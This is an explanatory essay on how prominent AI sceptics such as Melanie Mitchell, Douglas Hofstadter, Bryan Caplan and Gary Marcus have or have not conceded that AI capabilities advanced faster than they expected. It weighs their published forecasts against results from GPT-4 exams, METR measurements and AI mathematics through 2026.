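# What AI sceptics have conceded about the speed of AI progress

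## What counts as an admission that AI moved faster than expected?

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a number of known sceptics of artificial intelligence (AI) have said publicly that it improved faster than they expected. Some had argued for years that the prevailing method was a dead end, while others had never made a forecast and were just surprised. Readers tend to lump these remarks together. Schubert (2026) argued in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that the trends no longer favour a long wait for human-level AI. In response, a commenter named Ben West gave the sceptics credit because they "seem to mostly have updated", or had at least claimed never to have expected a long wait. Whether they did update, and about what, depends on the person and on what exactly they conceded.

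"Sceptic" is a loose word here. The best-known sceptics are critics of deep learning, the method that trains large networks of simple connected units on examples. They doubt that it leads to anything like human intelligence, at least without some missing ingredient. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review by Melanie Mitchell, quotes that line. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and the psychologist Gary Marcus are critics of this kind too. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was another, and *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* records his later surprise that "deep thinking could come out of" such a network.

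Other authors accept what the models can do but dispute what follows from it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology", expect AI to change society the way electricity did. They think diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, professions and daily life, takes much longer than invention. A new capability does not necessarily contradict their view, so a concession from them has to concern the pace of diffusion. The two camps do overlap, and Narayanan and Mitchell appear together at Princeton in *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*.

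Other sceptics are academics who doubted the models' abilities in their own subject, including mathematicians and computer scientists who thought research-level work would stay out of reach. Their doubts are usually the easiest to check, because there is a definite answer to whether a proof exists.

### The systems that the doubters were judging

A language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict text, then to follow instructions and solve problems. Mitchell's *Yale Review* essay illustrates the first stage with the unfinished sentence "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". The network estimates how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next. It should give *deserved* and *expected* high probabilities and *grapes* a very low one. A separate program then adjusts the network's parameters, which are the strengths of its connections, to make the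 word that actually came next more probable. The program repeats this over a vast store of web pages, books and transcripts. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters.

Scaling means improving a model by adding data, computing power and parameters, and for about a decade it accounted for most of the progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a later shift towards further training after the first stage and extra computation when the model is used. In reasoning training, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and is rewarded for the attempts that succeed. Models trained this way write out intermediate steps before they answer. The report gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A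 model without this training answers "a sugar cube" and invents reasons why the clues fit. A reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then correctly answers coffee.

Agents came next. Developers build them by adding software that gives a model tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a computer to run programs on, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

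Reasoning training and tools complicate any judgement about who was wrong. Someone who said in 2021 that next-word prediction would stall was describing a system quite different from those of 2026. A defender of that critic can say that it did stall, and that reasoning training and tools got progress going again. Others can reply that the later systems are still built on a network trained to predict text, and that many critics thought no system built that way could get this far.

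The events to which the remarks respond are these:

- In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first chatbot built on a large language model that the general public could easily use.
- In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which by the later estimate of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, could do about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person four minutes.
- In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available reasoning model.
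- During 2025 and 2026 coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code went from short programming jobs to ones that take an engineer a working day or more.
- In September 2026 OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.
- In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

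Progress was uneven over this period. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration that coincides with the reasoning models of 2024, and adds that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check. So someone who proves theorems and someone who edits novels can honestly give opposite reports of the pace.

Much of the dispute is also about the difference between capability (what a system can do at its best on a given kind of task) and reliability (how consistently it does the task correctly in ordinary use). METR has measured part of that gap. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and find the task length at which the model succeeds with a chosen probability. For GPT-4, that length is about four minutes at a 50 per cent success rate and 37 seconds at 80 per cent. *The METR Chart and Exponential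 AI Progress* points out that the task lengths at the higher success rate have also grown exponentially. A critic can consistently accept the four-minute figure and object to the 37-second one, but the objection has to be updated for each new model.

### Four things a speaker can grant

Suppose that in 2024 a legal translator predicts that a program will most likely produce a usable translation of a contract in 2030, with a one-in-five chance that it happens by 2026. In 2026 a program does it. "It can translate a contract" is a capability concession, which a colleague who had always expected this in 2026 could also make. "It came four years before the date I thought most likely" is a speed concession. The translator's prediction has not failed, because it gave this outcome a one-in-five chance. If the translator had written in 2024 that no program would manage it before 2030, they should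 admit they were wrong. Even that admission would not settle whether programs will translate poetry well by 2028. Concluding that they will from the speed of progress on contracts is extrapolation, which needs a separate argument.

The clearest examples of the middle two come from forecasters who are not sceptics. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted how long a software task the best model would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. The median guess was 24 hours, with a range from about 15 to about 40. Seven weeks later a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the January forecasts already felt "much too conservative". The measurement was still below the median forecast, and it was noisy, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 hours to 66. Cotra was conceding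 speed with ten months left, and anyone can check the concession because the forecast has a date and a number.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scores the formal forecasts he made in August 2025. By October 2026, three were still within their stated ranges and two had missed because progress was faster than he forecast. One miss was on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems. Todd had expected AI to reach 32 per cent by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September. Only the two misses are errors, while the other three forecasts fall under the general feeling that things went faster than expected.

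Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, went further than either. From about 2018 to 2021, Carlini regarded language models as toys with no practical use, even after GPT-3. "I was wrong. I have changed my mind," wrote Carlini (2025) in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*. Carlini gives the period, the belief and the reason for it, which was that next-word prediction could not keep a text coherent for more than a few paragraphs. Yet Carlini declines to extrapolate in the same essay, and would not be surprised if models outdid human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, nor if they merely became cheaper and somewhat better. The essay uses the American space programme as a caution. Someone projecting its progress forward in the 1960s would have expected bases on the Moon, but NASA's share of the federal budget soon halved and never recovered.

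Someone can forecast rapid AI progress without admitting that they were wrong before. Schubert was not retracting an earlier view when he argued that, given the growth in AI companies' revenue and in the length of tasks METR finds AI can complete, it is now more cautious to expect human-level AI soon. In one reply, Yarrow Bouchard argued that a trend needs a cause, and gave the example of a driver who presses the accelerator but does not go on to exceed the speed of light. Other critics accept AI's capabilities but dispute the projections. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, accepts that AI went from grade-school arithmetic to Navier–Stokes in three years, but objects that each addition to knowledge is harder to make than the last. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls real-world abilities impressive, but calculates that the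 task lengths people extrapolate from benchmarks are 33 times longer than those OpenAI sees in its own internal work, at an 80 per cent success rate.

Speakers differ on how far AI has to progress before it matters. For many the threshold is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. But definitions of AGI vary, so a person who "no longer rules out AGI" may have moved a long way or hardly at all. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams argues that the best sceptical arguments count against the speed and scale of progress that enthusiasts predict, but not its direction. As an example of how badly careful people could misjudge the speed, Williams cites a 2022 panel of superforecasters, people with proven records of prediction, who put the chance of an AI gold-medal score at the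 International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent. An AI achieved that score in July 2025.

### One remark, read closely

In a March 2026 interview with Benjamin Riley, who writes a newsletter about AI and human thinking, Mitchell said, "It's been surprising, in many ways, how fast this stuff has taken off" (Riley 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*). On its own, this looks like a clear case of a leading critic conceding that AI moved faster than she expected.

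Riley's question makes that reading doubtful. He had mentioned the "AI winter", a period when money and enthusiasm drain out of the field, and said that interest in AI had exploded in the last several years. Then he asked how all this had been for her emotionally. Mitchell's next sentence is about attention. She says researchers who go back a long way are "a little bemused to see the amount of interest" and the number of people who now want to talk to them. "Taken off" describes a boom in public interest at least as well as a jump in ability, and "this stuff" could cover the models, the products and the fuss around them. In the remark, Mitchell concedes that something about AI went faster than she expected, but she names no task she had thought machines couldn't do, withdraws no earlier claim, and makes no forecast. Later in the conversation she says that language models do not yet have the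 capacity for world models, which are internal representations of how things behave that a system can use to predict and plan.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) listed "conversational companions", along with self-driving cars and housekeeping robots, among the things that had proved much harder than many people expected. She also judged that the field's cycle of booms and winters was likely to continue. ChatGPT arrived within two years, which is awkward for the first statement, but Mitchell was describing other people's past hopes and did not say that such companions were far off. She gave no date for another winter, so five years without one are only weak evidence against her second statement. She also repeated an old joke about calling the first monkey to climb a tree progress towards the Moon, which is an argument against extrapolation that no later success on a single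 task can answer.

Four months after the Riley interview, Mitchell said something much stronger. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a podcast dated 23 July, the mathematician Steven Strogatz asked what had surprised her most about the past few years. She said it was that the field could get where it is just by training models on huge amounts of human language and images, and added, "I never would've dreamed it." Her answer is about the technology itself, and it specifies that she had not foreseen how far this method would go. It still stops short of an admission of error, because the 2021 chapter had called it a matter of debate whether more layers and more data would be enough. She also does not extrapolate the trend. Asked about mathematics, she wondered whether the machines' success there might resemble Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess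 champion Garry Kasparov, which did not carry over to other fields. The July podcast, rather than the March interview, is the source to cite for Mitchell's surprise.

Every other remark of this kind must also be quoted in the speaker's own words and dated, since surprise at GPT-4 in 2023 and surprise at a proof of the Riemann hypothesis are different admissions. It must appear with the question that prompted it and any earlier prediction the person made, as they worded it at the time. Without an earlier prediction, a remark can show that the person was surprised but not that they were wrong. Praise for a result that doesn't mention surprise is at most a concession about AI's capabilities.

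## Which doubters changed their minds over ChatGPT and GPT-4?

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, and Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, both expressed doubts about language models in print before GPT-4 came out. Within a few months of its release, both said that progress had surprised them. Because they had published their doubts, readers can see which of their beliefs changed and which didn't.

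### Douglas Hofstadter

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, Hofstadter published an essay in The Economist, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, about questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had put to GPT-3. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge crossed Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 answered October 2016. It gave 18 hours and 33 minutes as the record for walking across the English Channel, and said that a fried egg usually eats toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called the answers "not just clueless but cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He concluded that there were no concepts behind its prose, only a vast amount of absorbed text.

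In the same essay, Hofstadter wrote that he had never expected, or wished, to see fluent machine prose, self-driving cars and near-perfect speech transcription in his lifetime. He put machine consciousness at least decades away, then asked readers not to hold him to it, "since the world is changing faster than I ever expected it to". So the pace of progress had surprised him before ChatGPT, when he still thought the machines were hollow. That month the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, counted him among the correspondents who were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities.

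Hofstadter's trick questions were weaker evidence than they looked. One reply, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*, compared GPT-3 to a student bluffing through an exam, who assumes that the teacher wouldn't ask a question without an answer. It also pointed out that if the questions came in a single session, the first silly answer became part of the text that GPT-3 was continuing, which encouraged more silly answers. According to slides on the National Academies website, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski told a language model to reply "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions and gave it a few sample exchanges. When he asked the question about the bridge and Egypt, the model replied "Nonsense". Hofstadter had shown that GPT-3 was unreliable by default, but not that a model of this kind had no way to tell sense from nonsense.

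A year later Hofstadter had dropped the claim about concepts. The evidence is his interview with the podcast host Amy Jo Kim, posted on 29 June 2023 as *Doug Hofstadter*. He recalled learning to program around 1960, when one typing error would ruin a program, and coming to think of artificial intelligence as the art of making very rigid systems behave as if they were fluid. He saw no reason in principle why a machine should not rival a person, but he thought "it would be hundreds of years" before anything came close. Then Deep Blue beat Kasparov, other programs beat the best Go players, and programs went on to translate, answer hard questions in ordinary language and even write poetry. He described the effect as a trauma in which "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". Asked how soon machines would eclipse people, he said that part of him thought five years, part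 of him twenty, and part of him had no idea.

Hofstadter's "hundreds of years" is his 2023 recollection of what he once expected, so it should carry less weight than a forecast printed at the time. It has some independent support from a reader of Gary Marcus's newsletter, who recalls that Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that a computer would need general intelligence to play championship chess. That prediction, which chess programs that searched through trees of moves later proved wrong, fits the view that the fluid abilities of the mind would arrive together and were a long way off.

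Hofstadter granted the models some understanding because he judged that they now met a standard for meaning he had held for decades. In the mid-1960s he had written a program that strung random words into grammatical sentences, and he had asked himself what his own sentences had that the program's lacked. He concluded, and argued at length in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that symbols have meaning when they systematically track things in the world. In 2023 he applied the same test to ChatGPT. He said it still produced rubbish, such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3n+1 is odd (n = 1 gives 4), but most of its output was coherent, so he felt obliged to assign meaning to its symbols. He reasoned that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knows where on it we are. He also called the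 view that everything these systems produce is inherently meaningless "misleading and misled".

Another part of his theory held up less well. Kurt Gödel built a statement of arithmetic that, read on a second level, is about itself and means "I am not provable". Hofstadter thought that a self arises in a similar way, when a physical system such as a brain comes to contain a model of itself, which he calls a strange loop. What deep learning produced surprised him because signals in these networks travel only from input to output. He attributed his failure to foresee the result to naivety, and added that the human mind might be less mysterious and less complex than he had believed when he wrote his books.

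Hofstadter's alarm wasn't new in 2023. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, which brought the interview to wider notice, adds that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. He had also energetically criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3 in public, and readers who trusted that criticism had the most to learn from the interview.

Hofstadter remained critical of the models after the interview. In July 2023 he wrote an essay for The Atlantic after a reader sent him a text that GPT-4 had written in his voice. He told the real story of how he came to write *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and treated the imitation as an example of the fakery with which such models were flooding the world. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023) reproduces passages from the essay, including his remark that he found them "repellent and threatening to humanity". In a longer quotation in The Decoder's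 *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023), he called it a deep mistake to treat systems with no experience outside text as perfectly reliable authorities on the world, and feared that the mistake, repeated often enough, would undermine the nature of truth. This fits with the June interview, because a system can have ideas and still be a bad authority, and forgery can be objectionable even when the forger is intelligent.

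Hofstadter has since sounded more sceptical about machine consciousness. Mind Matters' *Computer scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious* reports that he rejected a reader's claim to have seen signs of consciousness in a chatbot's response, in a letter that Marcus published. Going by the comments under the letter on Marcus's newsletter, Hofstadter argued that a system which had read some science fiction could produce the same text, and he warned of "the power of the Eliza effect on intelligent humans". ELIZA was a 1966 chatbot, a few hundred lines long, in which people nevertheless saw a mind. One commenter, who had taken his 2023 statements for a reversal, was relieved. The letter does retreat from his strongest earlier views on machine consciousness, but nothing in those comments suggests that he went back to thinking that machine intelligence was centuries away.

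### Bryan Caplan

Caplan's doubt was much narrower. His colleague Alex Tabarrok had assured him that AI could already beat most of their economics students, so in January 2023 Caplan tested ChatGPT on his own labour economics midterm. *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* includes the whole exam, his model answers, ChatGPT's answers, and his reason for every mark. The exam had six true-or-false questions, each with two points for the verdict and eight for the explanation, and two short essays worth twenty points each. An A needed 60 points out of 100 and a D needed 25. Caplan had predicted a C-minus, his usual grade for students who repeat some relevant slogans without much comprehension.

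ChatGPT scored 31 on the exam, a D. It answered that licensing car mechanics might increase their number, and it confused absolute with comparative advantage, a basic distinction in trade economics. Caplan said the result reinforced his suspicion that enthusiasts pick out the best output to show people. Aaronson objected that for most of his life a program able to get a D on that exam would have been science fiction. Caplan granted that a D was impressive "in some sense" but couldn't get excited about it.

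Caplan explained his reasoning in *AI Bet!* (2023), where he announced a $500 bet with Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, running to January 2029. He estimated that at least 95 per cent of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and he saw no good reason to exempt AI. A reader replied that someone who always predicts "no" on that basis will nearly always be right but will miss every technology that matters.

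In March a reader named Collin Gray ran the same exam through GPT-4. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 points, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. He wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in three years, or an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He added, "An A already? Base rates have clearly failed me." The A came about six years earlier than he had forecast, so this is both a speed concession and an admission of error.

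Caplan first thought that GPT-4's training data included his January post, which contained model answers. Knowledgeable friends told him it didn't, and Aaronson also wrote in *On overexcitable children* (2023) that the data ended before the exam became public. Aaronson was working for OpenAI at the time, so he was informed but not independent. Caplan ran a better check in April, when he gave GPT-4 the midterm for a course he had never taught before and so had no earlier exams for. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he reported that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest in the class, and wrote, "This is the real deal."

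The marking is open to question too, since Caplan knew which paper was GPT-4's. But he had staked money and a long record of successful bets on the opposite result, so any bias probably ran against GPT-4. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett had also run and marked the first exam separately and given it 66, which is still an A, though Barnett's bias would have favoured GPT-4. Asked whether bad credit markets should make a selfish person keener to stay in education, GPT-4 answered "true" in Barnett's run and "false" in Gray's. It also did best where a good memory helps most. Caplan gave it full marks on the two questions about what Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had written. If it had scored only its average for the other four true-or-false questions on these two, its total would have fallen to 63.5, a narrow A.

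GPT-4 did much worse on another economist's exams. In *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, also from April 2023, a teacher at the University of Rochester gave it nine questions from recent finals in a second-year course. It scored four out of 90, and ChatGPT had scored zero. The A that Caplan gave GPT-4 showed that it could do well on his exams, which he had bet against, but not that Tabarrok had been right about economics students in general.

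Caplan thought it showed a good deal. "AI enthusiasts have cried wolf for decades. GPT-4 is the wolf," he wrote on Twitter, in a post that Aaronson quoted. Aaronson, who was exasperated by Noam Chomsky's refusal to credit the models, predicted that everyone else would come round in the same way, one at a time, when they saw an AI do a task they had designed and cared about. Caplan's concession was limited, because he still thinks the enthusiasts were wrong for decades. He called GPT-4 the exception that proves the rule, so he kept his 95 per cent figure and counted GPT-4 in the remaining five.

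### The two judgements in late 2026

Caplan's corrected view has held up. Economists have since moved from arguing about exams to arguing about jobs. A commenter on the bet had wanted this from the start, because an exam shows little about the skills a job requires. Jason Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, writes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did with thirty-five when he ran it. That would not have been a plausible claim about the system that got a D. Many of his friends and former colleagues disliked the claim, and it is his own estimate of work he knows well, not the result of a trial. He also distinguishes reproducing the council's past work from working out what it should do next.

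Hofstadter's revision is harder to judge because he revised a theory of mind, which has more parts than a forecast. He was right to stop thinking that human-level AI was centuries away. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, writes that AIs now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are well enough defined to judge, and the shorter of Hofstadter's guesses, five years from 2023, has not yet run out. Aaronson also argues that the strange loop should be discarded as an explanation of intelligence, as phlogiston and the aether were discarded in physical science. Nobody had to build self-reference into these models. They learned to talk about themselves the same way they learned to talk about plate tectonics, by learning to predict text.

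A follower of Hofstadter could reply that the loop emerges by itself during training, since *Gödel, Escher, Bach* never said that an engineer had to put it there. Aaronson anticipates this and doubts that anyone who hadn't grown up on the book would find the loop a useful way to think about language models. Alexis Hunt, one of his commenters, suspects that the models may have some capacity to introspect, but says it is hard to tell because they could easily be making up their reports. In the 2022 essay, though, Hofstadter had made the loop a condition of consciousness, and Aaronson doesn't rule that out, since for all anyone knows, self-reference may have something to do with subjective experience. Caplan could change his mind in about ten weeks because he had an answer key, but Hofstadter has none for consciousness, and his reply to the reader with the chatbot implies that he wouldn't accept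 a transcript as one.

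## What has Gary Marcus conceded, and what does he still dispute?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, is probably the best-known critic of language models. Unlike Caplan and Hofstadter, he has not reversed his position. Since 2022 he has praised particular results, some of them lavishly, while maintaining that they either support his earlier argument or do not affect it. The only error he plainly admits is about company valuations. Judging whether he should have admitted more requires knowing what he originally argued, which he often complains that people get wrong.

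### The argument before ChatGPT

In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Leah Hoffmann for the magazine Communications of the ACM, Marcus traced his doubts to an experiment from 1998. He trained small neural networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns the number it is given. The training examples were all even numbers, written in binary. The networks handled some new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. In binary, even numbers end in 0 (six is 110) and odd numbers end in 1 (seven is 111), so the networks had never needed to copy a final 1. Marcus concluded that neural networks are good at filling in between their training examples and bad at going beyond them. He likes to explain this with a distinction from philosophy between a list of all the even numbers and the meaning of "even number", and he thinks networks learn only the list.

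Marcus believes that today's much larger networks have the same flaw. His example is the puzzle about ferrying people and goods across a river in a small boat. Language models gave answers that looked like the standard solution but included absurd extra steps because, he argues, they have no real representation of a man or a boat. He gives the same explanation for why models don't reliably comply when told not to make things up.

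Marcus's 1998 result is weaker support for the theory than it seems. The rules "copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, and write 0 there" fit the even binary numbers in the training data equally well. People prefer the first rule because they have a lifetime of experience with copying. Marcus's networks had no such experience, but a network trained on a large part of the web might. There is also no agreed way to measure how far a new problem is from the training data, so a defender of the theory can always say after a success that the problem must have been close.

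In March 2022 Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He told Hoffmann that it was about why scaling would not produce AGI, and that people dismissed what he wrote in it about diminishing returns. His alternative was neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, logic or conventional programs. He compares the two halves to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System One, which is fast and automatic, and System Two, which is slow and deliberate. His favourite example of a successful hybrid is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. But he did not think a hybrid would be enough by itself, since a system would also need to observe something and build a world model of it.

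By the time of the interview, in late 2024, he felt that events were bearing him out, since the big companies were not getting the results they expected from their largest training runs. "Diminishing returns" was a fair description of what they were getting from more data and computing power. But it was a poor forecast for language models as a whole, because OpenAI had just released o1, and reasoning training soon had the models improving quickly again.

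### Seven predictions about GPT-4

On Christmas Day 2022, less than a month after ChatGPT came out, Marcus made seven "dark predictions" about its successor, GPT-4. He reprinted them for ChatGPT's third anniversary. He predicted that GPT-4 would still make foolish and unpredictable errors. Its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would be unreliable, and people would not be able to trust it for medical advice. It would hallucinate, stating falsehoods fluently. Programmers would not be able to connect its output dependably to other software. It would not be AGI, and it would not reliably follow a shared set of human values. Finally, models of its kind might be part of an eventual solution, but only part, because trustworthy AI would also need explicit knowledge and tools for reasoning and planning.

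GPT-4 was unreliable, as METR's figures and the Rochester economics finals illustrate. Marcus's predictions therefore did quite well, but they would have been hard to get wrong, because several depend on words like "reliable" and "trustworthy", which he didn't quantify. He also predicted little about what GPT-4 would do well, beyond brainstorming and first drafts. Someone who had relied on his predictions in January 2023 would have been as surprised as Caplan was by GPT-4's A.

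In November 2025, Marcus (2025) wrote in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* that GPT-4 had been pretty much as he anticipated and that every model since, up to and including GPT-5, had the same problems. GPT-5 helped his case because expectations had been so high. That August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had claimed that GPT-5 could do anything a PhD student could, which Marcus called absurd. Marcus also cited surveys showing that business use of AI was levelling off, and called ChatGPT a trillion-dollar experiment that had failed.

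In the same essay, Marcus also conceded that nobody could deny GPT-5 was more impressive than the original ChatGPT, and that language models "have certainly come a long way". But he said they had improved quantitatively, while qualitatively the core problems remained.

Much of his disagreement with the optimists comes down to that distinction, which is less secure than he makes it sound. Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to finish a job, and one mistake at any step ruins it. If the agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it finishes about 37 per cent of its jobs. At 99.9 per cent, it finishes about 90 per cent. Marcus could still find the same kind of mistake to show his readers, but an employer might reasonably turn down the first agent and pay for the second. The claim that models always fail in the same ways leaves out how often they fail, which an employer has to care about.

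Marcus also objected to forecasts that extend a curve, a mistake he calls the trillion-pound baby fallacy. A newborn doubles its weight in about five months, and if it kept doubling at that rate it would weigh a trillion pounds as a teenager. He described unpublished results from the AI researcher Niloofar Mireshghallah that compared progress on three tests. Progress looked exponential on a mathematics test, but on SWE-bench, a coding test, it seemed to have tailed off after a fast start. On the third test, which combined privacy with reasoning about other people's minds, it was slower and more linear. The fallacy is real, and the warning also applies to projecting METR's task lengths years ahead. The coding example has not held up well, though. A test scored as a percentage has to level off as models approach the top, whatever is happening to their ability, and within months Marcus himself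 saw the biggest advance in years in coding.

A few days after the anniversary essay, he called language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*. He thinks AGI is achievable and has at least a chance of doing society a great deal of good. He opened the anniversary essay with both beliefs because people often assume he thinks machines can never be intelligent.

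### Why Marcus counts Claude Code as a victory

In spring 2026 Marcus, who had recently pronounced ChatGPT a failure, wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the biggest single advance in AI since the language model. But in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* he credited the conventional software around the model, which limits the concession. Claude Code's source code had leaked, and he pointed to a central file of 3,167 lines, print.ts. He described it as in large part one big IF-THEN conditional, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, inside a loop that behaves the same way every time. Early AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky also wrote out rules for machines to follow. Marcus reasoned that Anthropic had resorted to this approach because language models, which work by probabilities, are too erratic when a pattern must be matched exactly.

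Marcus concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. Citing his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he called this "massive vindication" for himself and the hundreds of other researchers who had persisted with the approach. On X, he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code in the system, and denied that it was a victory for pure language models.

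Marcus is right about how Anthropic built the program. But line counts measure the program's size, not how much its rules contribute to the improvement. It would help to test an old model inside the new program, and the new model with only a bare loop and a few tools. Marcus would have a strong case if the old model did nearly as well as the new one, but he reports no such comparison.

His own examples count against him here. In the Claude Code post he lists Code Interpreter, which lets ChatGPT write and run programs, among the neurosymbolic systems. ChatGPT had that feature well before November 2025, and in the anniversary essay he noted that language models already used calculators and Python interpreters. So by his own classification, one neurosymbolic product was a failed experiment in November and another was a historic advance the following spring, and something else must explain much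 of the difference. He could answer that the amount of symbolic machinery matters and that Claude Code has a great deal of it, but that claim would also need to be tested by experiment. A reader who broadly agreed with him stretched the category further, commenting that OpenAI was already screening GPT-3's output with simple text matching. If that is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, almost every commercial chatbot has been one.

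In his 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus argued that two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, supported his position. A commenter on Hacker News accused him of a "motte and bailey", which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. According to the commenter, the bold claim was that language models are the wrong approach, and the modest one was that a language model that calls a code interpreter is what Marcus had wanted all along. Another user, hooah, replied with a passage from Marcus's 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, in which he said that nobody needed to abandon deep learning and compared it to a power screwdriver, which is useful alongside hammers and wrenches.

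Hooah is right about the dates. Marcus made the modest claim in 2018 and again in the seventh prediction about GPT-4, before any chatbot had significant tools. Marcus makes the same defence. He complained on X that people "misremember (or never read)" the 2022 essay. He said it concerned neither revenue nor the upper limits of AI, and that in it he argued only that scaling language models would not by itself lead to AGI, so developers would have to add symbolic tools. In another post, Marcus said he didn't see the laboratories' use of such tools as a failure, since he had recommended it for 30 years.

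But Marcus has also made bolder claims. In November 2025 he wrote that language models would never be much more than a commodity, and that without neurosymbolic systems and world models ChatGPT would probably never overcome its core problems. He also holds that networks fail to grasp abstract meaning, and tool use does little to support that claim. When Claude Code fixes a fault in a program, conventional code runs the tests and controls what the agent can access or change, but the network works out what the fault might be, chooses the tool and writes the repair. Similarly, someone who uses a calculator to check a household budget still has to understand the budget. Tool use therefore supports what Marcus said in 2018 about language models needing help, but not what he concluded in 1998 about what networks can learn.

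### A real step toward AGI, or a clever use of Lean?

Marcus had complained for some time that companies announce AI results in mathematics without explaining them. When Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, he pointed out in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that neither had published a technical description. Yet what OpenAI did disclose is awkward for him, because the company described its system as a language model that predicts the next token, with new general-purpose techniques and nothing designed specifically for mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model overturned an 80-year-old belief about a Paul Erdős problem on distances between points in a plane. Marcus (2026) called this "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*.

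On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results at once. Marcus replied the next day in a piece he said he had written in haste. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system could be a "legitimate step toward AGI". It could also, he wrote, be a clever use of artificially generated training data and Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and have "no generality whatsoever". He said nobody could tell which from OpenAI's report. The company had not described the model's architecture or training, given a failure rate, or said whether the model produced each proof in one attempt or by repeated trial and correction.

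Three days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) supplied some of this information. OpenAI had put about 4,000 open problems to the model and reported results on 372. It classed 63 per cent of those as full solutions and 27 per cent as solutions of special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about six in every hundred problems it attempted. The failure rate was high, as one would expect with problems that had defeated professional mathematicians. By then OpenAI had also withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The complaint about method still largely held, because OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results.

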